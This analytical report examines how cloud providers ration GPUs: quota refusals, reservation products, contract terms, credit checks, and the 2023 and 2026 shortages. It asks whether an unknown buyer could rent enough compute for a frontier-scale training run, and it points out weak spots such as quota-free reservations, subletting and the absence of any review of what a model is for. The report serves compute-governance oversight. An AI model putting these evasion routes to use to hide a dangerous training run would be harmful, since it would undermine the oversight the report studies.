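Google was already considering an account's billing history when it reviewed GPU requests in 2020. SRR (2020), a user of the programming forum Stack Overflow, asked for more GPUs on a five-day-old account with a paid billing plan. Google refused because of "insufficient service usage history". Its staff told SRR to wait for a billing cycle to finish, and a support officer explained that an account could build up "tenure" only by generating billing history. Google had approved all of SRR's similar requests on a different account,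 so the refusal depended on the account's age and not on who was asking.

Shank, who works at a venture studio (a firm that starts several companies a year), had the same trouble at AWS despite having an older account with a good record. Neither provider seems to have given much weight to the trust the customer had earned elsewhere.

Paying early doesn't always make up for a lack of billing history. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, Klyanchin (2020) reports that Google refused several requests in about 10 seconds each. After support blamed a lack of billing history, Klyanchin made a manual payment, waited 48 hours and tried again, without success. A payment shows that a customer has some money, but a month or two of ordinary bills also shows that the customer uses the service and that the card keeps working, which is harder for a fraudster with a stolen card to fake.

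Free credit can cause the same problem. A startup that wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models through Google reported in *Vertex AI Quota Increase Blocked (Service Usage History Error)* that Google refused a quota increase because of its usage history. Credits from Google's startup program had covered all its costs, so it had never paid a cash bill. In 2026, a postdoctoral researcher on a Google educational grant had one L4, a small GPU, in constant use and asked for a second. The automated system refused instantly, according to *Blocked by Automated GPU Quota Denials on Academic/Research Grant*. Support couldn't override the decision and referred the researcher to Sales, who didn't reply. The researcher suspected that the system penalized accounts without a commercial credit card. That is only a guess, but if it is right, the system didn't take into account that Google had already vetted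 the researcher for the grant.

Recent messages suggest that usage history still matters at Google. In *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?*, a customer with a paid account quotes a form with a field for a new value "between 0 and 0" and a notice that they are not eligible because of their service usage history. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, another customer saw the same range when requesting one GPU to train a small Korean speech model, at an expected cost of $35 to $140 a month. The request also failed when they used a typed command instead of the website.

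A long history of paying on time doesn't guarantee more quota either. The contractor miend had used Google Cloud for years without missing a payment, but the automated system still refused the request. When miend had worked on larger teams, getting more quota had never been an issue. Google may consider whether customers belong to an organization or how much they spend, but it keeps its criteria secret, so miend could not find out.

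Azure customers report similar trouble, with less explanation from Microsoft. Tim (2025), in *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing*, spent a week requesting 10 T4 and A100 GPUs in three US regions. The online form failed with a technical error, and Microsoft closed the support requests within minutes without replying. Tim's report doesn't show whether Microsoft doubted the customer, had no machines to spare or handled the requests badly.

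The history rules mainly delay a patient customer. Google told SRR to wait one billing cycle, and AWS gave the Bedrock customer similar advice. Shank recommends that new companies open accounts early, with several providers, and ask for quota before they need it. Someone planning a dangerous training run could do the same by waiting a few months and paying some ordinary bills. It is less clear how much quota they would get, since none of these customers reports how many GPUs an account can get after its first month or its first year.

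### What forum complaints can't show

Forum complaints over-represent refusals, because people who get the quota they asked for have little reason to post. SRR and miend mention earlier approvals only in passing, while complaining about a later refusal. No provider appears to publish its approval rate, either overall or by account age or number of GPUs. The cases can show that providers refuse some harmless customers, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens or how likely an unknown customer is to be approved.

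They also involve very small requests. Most of these customers wanted one or two GPUs of a kind much weaker than an H100, and the largest request was for about 10. A customer who could afford the 32,500 H100s in the worked example would have no reason to rely on the automated system that refuses a student one T4, though that system would be unlikely to grant the student such a large request either. Google refers customers it refuses to its sales team, and Microsoft tells those with large-scale needs to contact support. A customer making a purchase that large would be negotiating with people who have a strong reason to make the sale.

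## Reading a reserved-capacity contract: commitment, deposit and credit

A customer who wants thousands of H100s usually has to sign a contract for them, because a higher quota doesn't make the machines available. Desai explains in *GPU Quota vs Capacity* that Crusoe, a neocloud, never offers on-demand rental of B200s, GB200s or the H100s built for large machines. A customer with a quota of 128 H100s still can't start one without negotiating a fixed-term contract with Crusoe's sales team. Support staff refer requests for these chips to that team.

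Providers have good reason to sell this way. When a customer within an on-demand quota rents a machine for an hour and leaves, someone else will probably take it. A customer with 32,500 H100s, the number needed to finish the worked example in 90 days, takes up a large part of a data center. The provider may have to buy the chips first, often with borrowed money, so it needs some assurance that the customer will pay for long enough to cover the cost.

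### Reservations a customer can book online

AWS and Google also sell short reservations online, without negotiation. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, one Capacity Block holds up to 64 machines, or 512 H100s, which AWS places close together on a fast network. Customers can book a block between 30 minutes and eight weeks ahead, and can't cancel it. An organization can hold at most 256 machines, or 2,048 H100s, in blocks on any one date across all its accounts.

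The customer enters a machine type, a number of machines, a duration and a range of dates, and AWS offers a block at a particular place, time and price. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* lists durations of one to 14 days, or whole weeks up to 182 days. The price depends on supply and demand but doesn't change after purchase. AWS said in a blog post, written when blocks lasted at most 14 days, that it charges the whole price up front and bills it within 12 hours. If longer blocks work the same way, AWS would bill a customer who booked 2,048 H100s for 182 days at October's price about $24.5 million within 12 hours.

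AWS applies a quota to these blocks even though payment up front should remove any worry about unpaid bills. AWS Fundamentals lists a default of zero, per account and per organization, for blocks of every H100-class GPU that AWS sells this way. Classmethod's *キャパシティブロック予約を利用して P5 系 インスタンスを起動する際に、考慮する制限値を教えてください* (2024), a Japanese support article, explains that the account quota counts the vCPUs in all H100 blocks active at the same time in a region. The full 256 machines would need a quota of 49,152 vCPUs. Because the default is zero, a new customer has to ask for an increase, and Jamison lists "insufficient usage history" as one of the usual causes of refusal.

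Google's system looks much easier for a stranger to use. According to Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*, a customer checks when GPUs will be free through the Dynamic Workload Scheduler, then requests 1 to 80 machines, or up to 640 GPUs at eight per machine, for 1 to 90 days. The start must be at least 87 hours away. Google reviews the request within a minute, and the only reason it gives for rejection at this stage is a lack of machines in the zone. The customer pays nothing until the start date. Cancellation is free if the start is more than 30 days away, or within 24 hours of approval if the start is at least four days away.

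Google requires no GPU quota for these reservations, only quota for extras such as disks and internet addresses. On paper, a customer whose ordinary limit is zero or one GPU could book 640 for 90 days, which would cost about $3.8 million at October's price. Google doesn't mention a limit on the number of requests. It may well have an unpublished check on bills that large, so anyone relying on its low default quotas should test a calendar request from a new account.

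Azure has no equivalent for its large H100 machines. Customers with a paid account and enough quota can reserve many other kinds of machine for as long as they like, at the hourly rate and with no commitment. But Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation* excludes the ND series, which includes Azure's eight-GPU H100 machines, both in the edition for Azure's Chinese cloud and in an older global edition. Azure also sells one- and three-year "reserved instances", but these only provide a discount and don't guarantee that a machine will be available.

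| | AWS Capacity Block | Google calendar mode | Azure capacity reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest booking | 512 H100s per block, 2,048 per organization | 640 GPUs per request | Large H100 machines excluded |
| Longest booking | 182 days | 90 days | No fixed term |
| Notice | 30 minutes to 8 weeks | At least 87 hours | None |
| Payment | Up front | From the start date | Hourly rate, used or not |
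| Default limit | 0 | No GPU quota needed | The customer's ordinary quota |

All of these bookings are far smaller than the worked example's cluster. One full AWS block has 1.6 percent of the 32,500 H100s, and AWS's limit for a whole organization is about 6 percent. Sixteen organizations at that limit would together have enough H100s, but each would need its own quota approved, and the machines wouldn't form one cluster.

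A long booking makes up some of the difference. By the formula, 2,048 H100s running for 182 days would do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the European Union's threshold. The same number of B200s would do more than twice as much, more than GPT-4's training run took, and using 8-bit numbers could bring the total to about half that of the worked example. The customer would need at least four blocks, and AWS might offer them in different zones. Still, this is a lot of computation for a product that customers order from a web page, and the zero default is the main barrier for a new customer.

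### Who buys under longer contracts

*The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that most GPU rental happens under contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis is a chip research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and arranges some rentals itself. It divides the market into three parts by contract length.

Rentals of under three months, which include on-demand and spot machines, often use capacity a provider has left over, though a few companies such as Runpod and Lambda specialize in short rentals. Contracts of three months to about three years go to a wide range of buyers. Smaller AI labs and companies built around AI products mostly sign for one to three years. One-year contracts also attract large buyers who need extra machines and customers that aren't AI labs. The longest contracts, of four or five years, go mainly to the big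 AI labs.

SemiAnalysis describes labs' contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts of computing, or more, and equates these with about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, a recent Grace Blackwell model. At the speed used in the earlier estimates, 24,000 of these GPUs would finish the worked example in about 48 days. An unknown customer willing to take 90 days would need about 27 megawatts, a little over half of a 50-megawatt deal.

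Sellers like long contracts too. One deal with a lab can bring in as much revenue as dozens of smaller ones, and it takes less work to sell. Most large neoclouds want at least a year and prefer two or three. In early 2026, when GPUs were scarce, some smaller labs and AI companies signed for more than four years and paid over 20 percent in advance. SemiAnalysis says prepayments of that size had been unusual for contracts that long.

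### What 32,500 H100s would cost

The training run in the worked example needs about 70 million GPU-hours. In March 2026, an H100 under a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis, so the run would use about $165 million of GPU time. If the seller insisted on a full year, the customer would have to pay for 285 million GPU-hours, or about $670 million. A 20 percent prepayment on that total would be about $134 million.

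Prices have risen since then. EconoTimes reported the October index of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53 across 36 listings by 34 providers. Neither figure is a one-year contract price, so the table gives only a rough idea of what a year would cost now.

| Price per H100-hour | 90 days | One year | 20 percent prepayment on a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 (one-year contracts, March 2026) | $165 million | $670 million | $134 million |
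| $2.74 (actual rentals, October 2026) | $192 million | $780 million | $156 million |
| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $248 million | $1 billion | $201 million |

A customer who must sign for a year can avoid paying for nine idle months by training more slowly on fewer GPUs. About 10,800 H100s could finish the same run in 270 days. At March's price, a one-year contract for them would cost about $222 million, and a 20 percent prepayment would be $44 million. The customer might also recover some of the cost by renting out the cluster after the run. SemiAnalysis had heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters.

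Some sellers accept shorter contracts at a much higher price. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared what customers pay each year for a megawatt of computing in the financial newsletter *Adding It Up*. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt. Three-year contracts with IREN, another neocloud, brought in just over $20 million, and the five-year contracts ranged from $9.7 million to $18.7 million.

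For 27 megawatts, the short-term rate comes to about $265 million for 90 days. The five-year rates come to only $65 million to $125 million for the same 90 days, but the customer would owe $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion over the whole contract. These figures are rough because the contracts cover different chips and may measure megawatts differently, but they suggest that a customer with enough cash could rent a frontier-scale cluster for a single run without committing to it for years.

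Well-known AI developers also get flexible terms. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google, for which Cape Fear Advisors cites an HSBC price estimate, can be ended on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Such terms are less risky for the seller when the customer is Google.

### Why credit is the central question

The amounts in the table are mostly promises to pay. A customer who prepays 20 percent of a one-year contract still owes the other 80 percent, and the seller has to judge whether the customer will pay it.

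CoreWeave's customers mostly sign "take-or-pay" contracts, which require them to pay for the agreed capacity whether or not they use it. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* puts the average contract length at about five years. At the end of 2025, the company had a backlog of $66.8 billion in expected revenue, about 13 times its revenue for that year. It pays for most of its equipment with loans backed by these contracts, so it may have trouble repaying its lenders if a large customer stops paying.

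Suppose a customer signed for 32,500 H100s for a year at $2.35 per GPU-hour, finished its training run after 90 days and stopped paying. If the provider then rented the GPUs to someone else at $1.70, SemiAnalysis's figure for October 2025, it would earn about $140 million less over the rest of the year than the contract promised. If the GPUs also stood idle for 60 days before it found new customers, it would lose another $80 million.

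A 20 percent prepayment of $134 million would cover most of the first loss, but only if the provider kept it as security. If the provider counted it toward the first bills, it would run out before training ended. If the price had risen in the meantime, the provider might lose nothing and could even earn more from the next customer.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, found that interest rates on AI hardware loans in 2026 depended on whose credit backed the loan. CoreWeave's rates ranged from 7 to 15 percent. It borrowed $8.5 billion at about 7 percent, backed by a contract with Meta. Another loan, for $2.6 billion, was backed by CoreWeave's own guarantee and covered only 70 percent of the cost of the GPUs.

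Borrowing $1 billion at 15 percent instead of 7 percent adds $80 million a year in interest. An unknown customer who offers the same hourly price as Meta is therefore worth less to the seller. Even small differences in rates matter to CoreWeave, which told shareholders that it cut its average borrowing cost by more than three percentage points in 2025, saving about $700 million a year.

*What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the interest rate on loans backed by customers' contracted payments at 9.12 percent. Neocloud customers pay a fixed price, part of it in advance, which reduces the amount the neocloud has to borrow.

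Lenders may have become stricter since. Feeley (2026) argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, a personal newsletter, that they now want borrowers to have a source of repayment that doesn't depend on the price of computing, because GPUs lose value faster than borrowers pay off the loans. Feeley quotes Elon Musk as writing that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" lending to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. Musk is not a neutral observer, since his company SpaceX also rents out GPUs. If he is right, the change could hurt or help an unknown customer, because a neocloud couldn't borrow much against that customer's promise to pay but might be eager for cash upfront.

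A customer with weak credit can sometimes rely on someone else's. SemiAnalysis describes a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler signs the contract with a neocloud and resells the computing to an AI lab. The neocloud can borrow cheaply because its lenders are relying on the hyperscaler's excellent credit, and the hyperscaler keeps a share of the revenue. An unknown customer would need a similar backer, such as a rich investor, a parent company or a government. The backer would presumably investigate the customer before risking hundreds of millions of dollars, but the company that owns the GPUs would have less reason to do so.

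### What a seller learns about the buyer

A seller negotiating a contract for 32,500 H100s learns much more about the customer than a provider learns from a quota request. It knows the company's legal name, who signed the contract, and at least which bank the money comes from. To judge whether the customer could pay for a year or more, the seller would also want to see the company's accounts, owners and sources of funding, as would a lender relying on the contract. Providers don't publish a list of these checks, but it's hard to believe that a seller would risk more than $100 million without them.

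The seller also learns about the customer's technical plans. According to SemiAnalysis, AI labs strongly influence the design of the clusters they rent, including the storage, network and ordinary processors. CoreWeave says it tailors its service to the customer's business goals and type of work, such as training models or running finished ones. A customer who wanted all 32,500 GPUs on one fast network would struggle to hide that it was planning a large training run.

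The seller can't be sure that the customer will keep to its plans, however. CoreWeave advertises that customers can move their capacity between training and running models, so a company could sign a contract to run a chatbot and then use the same GPUs to train a new model. The biggest labs also often rent "bare metal", machines without most of the provider's software, and set up more of the system themselves. A sustained training run would probably show up in CoreWeave's tools for monitoring GPUs, network and storage, but the tools wouldn't reveal what the model was for.

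In their written instructions, Google Cloud and Nebius ask for little information from customers who want large reservations. Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team* lists what a customer must tell sales staff to reserve a cluster, including the project number, the type and number of machines, the location, the dates, and technical choices about maintenance, storage and sharing, but the list doesn't include what the cluster is for. Nebius asks customers to tell their manager how many GPUs they want and for how long, and a customer without a manager can ask technical support to find one. By comparison, an amateur 3D modeler who appealed to AWS over one machine was advised to give a fuller explanation than this.

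Google's staff may well ask in conversation what the machines are for, especially if they have never heard of the customer. But once they have drafted the reservation and the customer has submitted it, Google approves it within minutes. The customer commits to pay for the machines from the start date, whether or not it uses them. If the customer's quota is too low on that date, Google raises it automatically, so the quota no longer provides a second check on a customer the sales staff have accepted.

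CoreWeave similarly describes its contracts as setting an amount of capacity, a term and an obligation to pay. Its description doesn't mention any review of what the customer's model will be able to do. The seller's questions about accounts and owners would still hinder a customer who wanted to stay anonymous, and most unknown customers couldn't produce $134 million or convince a lender that they could pay the rest. If a customer offered the whole $670 million in advance, the seller might still worry about sanctions or stolen money, but it would no longer need to know whether the customer could pay next year's bills.

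## Judging rationing in a shortage: who was served in 2023 and 2026

When GPUs are scarce, a provider has to turn some customers away. In the shortages of 2023 and 2026, large clusters went mostly to customers who signed for several years, paid much of the bill in advance or already held the machines. An unknown customer was at a disadvantage on all three counts, but could make up much of the difference with money and patience.

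### Why sellers don't just raise the price

GPU rents rise in a shortage, but usually not fast enough to balance supply and demand. According to SemiAnalysis, providers rarely change their fixed prices for on-demand machines except when too many machines are idle or all of them are busy. Nebius, for example, raised its on-demand prices by 29 percent on June 1, 2026, MEXC reported. Kavout's *Why are NVIDIA H100 GPU rental prices surging by 40%* reports that Nebius raised its H100 price by about another 17 percent on October 1. Between increases, a customer willing to pay more can't bid for a machine already in use, and the current user can keep it by leaving it on. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand customers were doing this in early 2026, even after price increases.

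Sellers negotiate the price of longer contracts, but the highest hourly price isn't always the best offer. Cheah's *$2 H100s* puts the cost of buying and installing an H100 at $50,000 or more, before electricity and cooling. A customer who pays $4 an hour for one year brings in about $35,000 per GPU, and the provider has to recover the rest at whatever price it can get the next year. One who pays $2.35 an hour for five years brings in about $103,000. Lenders also prefer the longer contract, because it can cover the whole life of the loan.

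Cheah, whose company runs AI models for customers, says that older providers had lost money when GPU rents collapsed after the cryptocurrency boom. So when AI companies began competing for H100s, these providers used the high prices to secure long commitments instead of renting to the highest bidder each month.

Nvidia doesn't sell its chips to the highest bidder either. According to *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (王 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call, Colette Kress, the company's finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors that all customers pay the same price. Price changes also take time. In August 2026, Nvidia was planning adjustments for the quarter that begins around February 2027, to cope with the rising cost of memory (鲍, 2026, *英伟达电话会*). Demand was already far above supply, so Nvidia needed another way to decide who got chips first.

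### How clouds chose customers in 2023

Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022. Cheah writes that the chips arrived in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT set off a rush of investment in AI startups. Rents started at about $4.70 an hour and rose above $8, and the wait for new machines peaked at six months or more.

Providers pushed customers to commit for three to five years at more than $4 an hour, typically with 50 to 100 percent paid upfront. Startups that built their own models, especially image generators, accepted these terms to get to the front of the line for a new cluster. They hoped to finish a model quickly and use it to raise more money. Their investors' cash could buy them a place in line even if they didn't have a long record as cloud customers.

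Cheah estimates that training even a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch took at least 16 machines, or 128 H100s. Renting them at $4 an hour each for three years would cost about $13.5 million, with at least $6.7 million due upfront. On the same terms, the 32,500 H100s in the worked example would cost about $3.4 billion, with at least $1.7 billion due upfront. It's also doubtful that anyone could have rented that many in one place. Cheah describes existing clusters of about 1,000 machines, a quarter of the number needed, as too small for the biggest developers, which were starting to build their own.

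Other evidence suggests many customers paid less. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100 contracts, apparently for one year, at $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023, with 25 percent paid in advance. That range covers only the middle half of surveyed prices, so startups in a hurry may have paid more. If both accounts are right, the customers with the least time and bargaining power paid much more than others for the same chip.

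A large buyer would also have stood out. Cheah estimated in 2024 that fewer than 50 teams worldwide were in the market for 16 or more H100 machines to train models. An unknown buyer asking for 4,000 machines would have been one of the largest customers in this small market. That would not have stopped the sale, but the provider would have had good reason to ask who the buyer was.

Cheah describes how cloud providers chose among their customers, but not how Nvidia chose among cloud providers. Nvidia has since explained some of its own choices in the 2026 shortage.

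### The shortage of 2026

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the demand to AI agents, which run for long periods and make many requests, and to tools that generate images and video. High memory prices also slowed the growth of supply. They led server makers to raise their own prices sharply, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

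By February, on-demand H100s were sold out. By March, SemiAnalysis found it increasingly hard to rent H100s, H200s or B200s for any length of time. When it looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none, and most had no H100 or H200 contracts about to expire. Across the market, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on AWS's spot market.

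SemiAnalysis sells data on GPU prices and helps AI labs find machines, so it benefits when people worry about shortages. But some of its evidence comes from its own attempts to rent GPUs, which makes that evidence more convincing than a provider's statement that business is good.

| | 2023, according to Cheah | Early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| H100 price per hour | $4.70 to more than $8 | $1.70 rising to $2.35, for one year |
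| Wait for new machines | Six months or more at the peak | About five or six months |
| Contract length sellers wanted | Three to five years | At least one year, preferably two or more |
| Payment in advance | 50 to 100 percent | Typically 25 percent |

H100s were much cheaper in 2026 than in 2023 but still sold out, so a low price is poor evidence that an unknown customer can find machines. The smaller prepayment made it easier for a well-funded newcomer to afford a contract, if a provider had any machines available.

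The shortage continued after March. 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand Should Have Every AI* (2026) quoted Kress in May as saying that rents had risen since the start of the year by 20 percent for the H100 and 15 percent for the A100, a chip from 2020. In June, Nebius raised its on-demand prices and increased the price of preemptible machines by 51 percent. Its published quotas seem to leave those machines open to new customers, so the increase made one possible way around its GPU limits more expensive.

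On September 7, the rental price of an H100 on the trading platform Ornn was $3.28 an hour, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The H200 cost $4.56 and the B200 $6.75. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were apparently turning to older ones.

Kress told investors on November 17 that some customers were renewing long contracts for Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60 percent since its launch. AI companies were charging less per token, but people were using the models so much more that demand for chips kept growing. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, up 110 percent from a year earlier.

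These statements come from a company that wants customers to believe its chips hold their value, and "up to twice" describes only the most extreme renewals. According to VectorShift, Nvidia also said in November 2025 that the clouds were sold out and that its installed GPUs were fully in use. At the time, one-year H100 contracts were still close to their lowest price, and SemiAnalysis was recording on-demand prices of $2.20 to $3.00. An overseer who relied only on Nvidia's description would have had trouble distinguishing that market from the much tighter one four months later.

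### How Nvidia decides which customers get chips first

On the November call, a TD Cowen analyst asked whether Nvidia would change how it divided supply among large clouds, AI labs and neoclouds. Kress answered that before arranging a shipment, Nvidia checks that the customer's data center can receive the machines and that the project is funded. It wants customers to be able to connect the machines to power in the quarter they arrive. If a customer's credit rating is below investment grade, Nvidia may also ask whether the customer's own clients have promised to buy the computing.

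This last question could help or hurt an unknown customer. A neocloud with weak credit needs signed clients to get chips, so it has a reason to accept an unknown customer with cash. But Nvidia may want to know that the customer is committed, and a neocloud could show that more easily for a famous AI lab. None of the checks Kress described concerns what the clients plan to do with the chips.

Large clouds bought $48.7 billion of Nvidia's data-center products in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to *营收翻倍、数据中心暴涨117%，英伟达还能狂奔多久？* (苏, 2026). A second group, which includes neoclouds, AI companies, governments and other businesses, bought $40.3 billion. Sales to this group had grown 138 percent in a year, compared with 102 percent for the large clouds. An unknown customer therefore probably had a growing number of sellers to approach, even in a shortage. But the biggest companies also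 rent from neoclouds, so the figures don't show how much of the second group's capacity reached small customers.

Nvidia also has financial ties to some of the companies that need its chips. It has invested almost $50 billion in leading AI labs, according to 鲍, and has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a site in Ohio that will house computers for OpenAI. Nvidia hasn't said that its investments affect who gets chips first. But a guarantee helps a project get funding, and Nvidia checks for funding before it ships, so companies it backs have an advantage that others would find hard to match.

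### Why GPU price indexes disagree

Anyone using prices to judge GPU scarcity has to know what each index measures. In October 2026, two measures of H100 rental prices differed by almost 30 percent, and EconoTimes warned that they weren't directly comparable.

| Measure | H100 price per hour | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised prices | $3.53, October 2026 | The median of 36 on-demand listings |
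| Actual rentals | $2.74, October 2026 | Completed rentals from neoclouds, with larger volumes counting more |
| One-year contracts | $2.35, March 2026 | SemiAnalysis's monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers |
| SemiAnalysis composite | $2.80, March 2026 | Prices from clouds and marketplaces, combined with the survey |

A provider may have no machine to rent at its advertised price. Completed rentals show what customers paid but leave out those who found nothing to rent. Contract prices are usually lower because the customer commits for longer and pays part of the bill in advance. SemiAnalysis says that providers often change their advertised prices only after contract prices have shifted.

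The way an index combines prices can hide a shortage. SemiAnalysis's composite gives more weight to hyperscalers, excludes sudden jumps that look implausible and blends in new survey results gradually. It showed no sign of the shortage between October 2025 and March 2026, when it slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 while SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price rose almost 40 percent.

Timing matters too. The index of actual rentals that EconoTimes cited had risen 4.6 percent in 30 days, which puts it at about $2.62 in mid-September. Ornn's price was $3.28 just over a week earlier. EconoTimes doesn't name its index, so either H100 rents fell by a fifth in that time or the two figures cover different rentals. Both are plausible, since Ornn's price had moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within a month.

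None of these indexes measures whether a new customer can get machines. For on-demand rentals, SemiAnalysis considers the share of machines in use a better guide to demand than the price. An overseer could learn more by asking providers how many GPUs they have free and how many will come off contract in the next six months.

### What decided who got GPUs

Existing customers had the strongest position in 2026. AI labs kept renewing the contracts on their older clusters, so those machines never returned to the market. In early 2026, some customers renewed H100s at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. By November, some were paying twice as much, but existing customers still had machines to renew.

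Contract length and prepayment mattered in both shortages. According to SemiAnalysis, providers in 2026 chose the best group of customers for each cluster over time, and even chose when contracts started and ended. A customer the provider didn't know could offer to pay more in advance or sign for longer, as some smaller AI companies did.

Large customers had an advantage. Some of the biggest neoclouds stopped renting out single eight-GPU machines, turning away small customers while still negotiating with large ones. In this respect, a shortage has the opposite effect from a quota, which lets a new customer have a few GPUs but makes it hard to get thousands.

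A customer's intended use had some indirect influence on who got GPUs. Providers favored AI labs because labs wanted huge clusters for years, and a startup that planned to train its own model in 2023 would accept terms that others refused. But these were commercial criteria, and a developer of a dangerous model could meet them as easily as anyone else. Neither Cheah nor SemiAnalysis describes a provider considering what a model might be able to do.

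### The cost to academics and small firms

A university laboratory or small company that needed 64 H100s for a year would have paid about $950,000 at October 2025's contract price and $1.3 million at March 2026's. With 25 percent due in advance, it would have needed about $330,000 upfront at the March price. For a group that depends on annual grants, the year-long commitment could be a bigger obstacle than the hourly price, because the group may not know whether it can pay next year's bills.

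Small users often need far fewer GPUs than that, but a shortage affects them too. Cheah says most fine-tuning takes one to four machines. Jobs of that size suit on-demand rental, which sold out in February 2026, or a single-machine contract, which some large neoclouds stopped offering. An academic who still had a quota for eight H100s might have found none available. The same scarcity may be why Google refused the postdoctoral researcher's request for a second small GPU in 2026, since Google considers available stock when it decides on quotas.

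The 2023 shortage cost startups money, even those that got GPUs. Many had committed to three or more years at a high price, and some received their machines after they had already given up on training their own models.

### Whether a shortage stops an unknown buyer

In March 2026, the shortage of machines would almost certainly have stopped an unknown customer from renting 32,500 H100s immediately, and probably a well-known customer too, unless that customer already had a cluster. Half of SemiAnalysis's providers couldn't supply 64 GPUs, and 32,500 is about 500 times as many.

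But a customer who could wait had a better chance. AI labs deal with shortages by reserving machines months before a data center opens, and a customer the sellers don't know could try to do the same for a training run the following year. The training run in the worked example needs about 12,900 Grace Blackwell GPUs for 90 days, less than 1% of the 2 million additional GPUs that Amazon alone planned to install, according to 鲍. A six-month shortage delays such a customer by about six months, unless sellers keep giving new machines to customers they know.

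A newcomer could try to outbid those customers for H100s whose contracts are about to expire. If the current users originally paid $2.65 to $3.30 an hour, SemiAnalysis's range for late 2023, and are willing to renew at twice that price, the newcomer would have to offer more than $5.30 to $6.60. The 70 million GPU-hours in the worked example would then cost about $370 million to $460 million, compared with $165 million at March's contract price. A provider might also refuse to give up a reliable customer for a 90-day rental. If the newcomer had to pay for a full year, the bill would be $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion.

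These estimates are deliberately high because they apply the steepest renewals Kress described to every machine. A large company, a government or a few very rich people could still afford that much. But money would not solve the problem of finding enough machines in one place at one time. A newcomer who tried to assemble a cluster from several providers would lose much of the benefit of a fast network and would have to tell many sellers what it was looking for.

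A rich newcomer could avoid cloud providers by building a data center and buying chips from Nvidia, but would then find it harder to remain unknown. Nvidia asks about the site and the funding, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in September that the company tracks data-center projects around the world, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋：我们投1块拿回100块，这算循环融资？那多来点* (2026). A customer who rents space in someone else's data center may be less visible, because Nvidia could know about the building without knowing who will use every machine in it.

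Subletting is probably the easiest way for a stranger to get a moderate number of GPUs in a shortage. A company that signed for 1,024 H100s at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 could have sublet them at $2.35 in March for a profit of about $16,000 a day. Rising rents make providers more selective, but they also give customers a reason to sublet, and those customers may know much less than the provider about checking a stranger.

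## Judging rationing in a surplus: 2024 to 2025 and late 2026

When GPUs sit idle, turning a customer away costs the provider money. H100 rental prices fell from more than $8 an hour in 2023 to $2 or less in some auctions by August 2024, and owners of unused clusters began renting them out for days or weeks. The hyperscalers kept their quotas, but new customers could go to other sellers. Most of the clusters on offer then were far too small for the 10^26 FLOP training run in the worked example, but some of those on offer in the surplus that began in November 2026 are large enough.

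### What an idle GPU costs its owner

An idle GPU earns nothing, and it loses value as newer chips arrive. Cheah calculated in 2024 that someone buying an H100 to rent out by the hour needed more than $2.85 an hour to do better than the stock market, and would probably lose money below $1.65. But once an owner has bought the chip, any rent that covers electricity, cooling and other running costs is better than none, so rents can fall below the level at which buying another H100 makes sense.

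For the same reason, an owner may accept a customer who wants the machines for a week instead of a year. SemiAnalysis found that providers had plenty of GPUs before late 2025, competed on price, and cared most about keeping machines in use before the next generation of chips made them less valuable.

A provider with idle GPUs will presumably also screen customers less, because a review takes staff time and may lose the sale. The provider also loses less from an unpaid bill. A customer who never pays for an idle machine costs it some electricity, but in a shortage the same customer would have taken the place of a paying one.

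This reasoning works better for small rentals than for large ones. Lenders still care about a large customer's credit, and if that customer stops paying during a surplus, the provider will have more trouble replacing them. A surplus should therefore weaken the checks on a customer who wants eight GPUs much more than the checks on one who wants thousands.

### How prepaid clusters became surplus stock

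Much of the surplus in 2024 came from clusters that startups had reserved during the 2023 shortage to train their own models. Then open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3 became good enough that most of these companies could fine-tune one instead, which took far fewer GPUs. Others finished training a model and no longer needed the cluster.

These companies had already paid for the machines or still owed rent on them, so they tried to recover some of the money by offering their spare GPUs through resellers and marketplaces, including Runpod, SFCompute, Together.ai, Vast.ai and GPUlist.ai. According to Cheah, they would rather undercut the main providers than match their prices and risk getting no customers. Some resellers charged fixed prices, while others ran auctions or open listings, which pushed prices down further.

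More GPUs also became available for other reasons. Providers received H100s that Nvidia should have shipped in 2023. Meta, xAI and other large developers were moving to clusters they had built themselves, so they needed to rent fewer GPUs. Customers who only wanted to run finished models could also choose cheaper chips from AMD or Intel.

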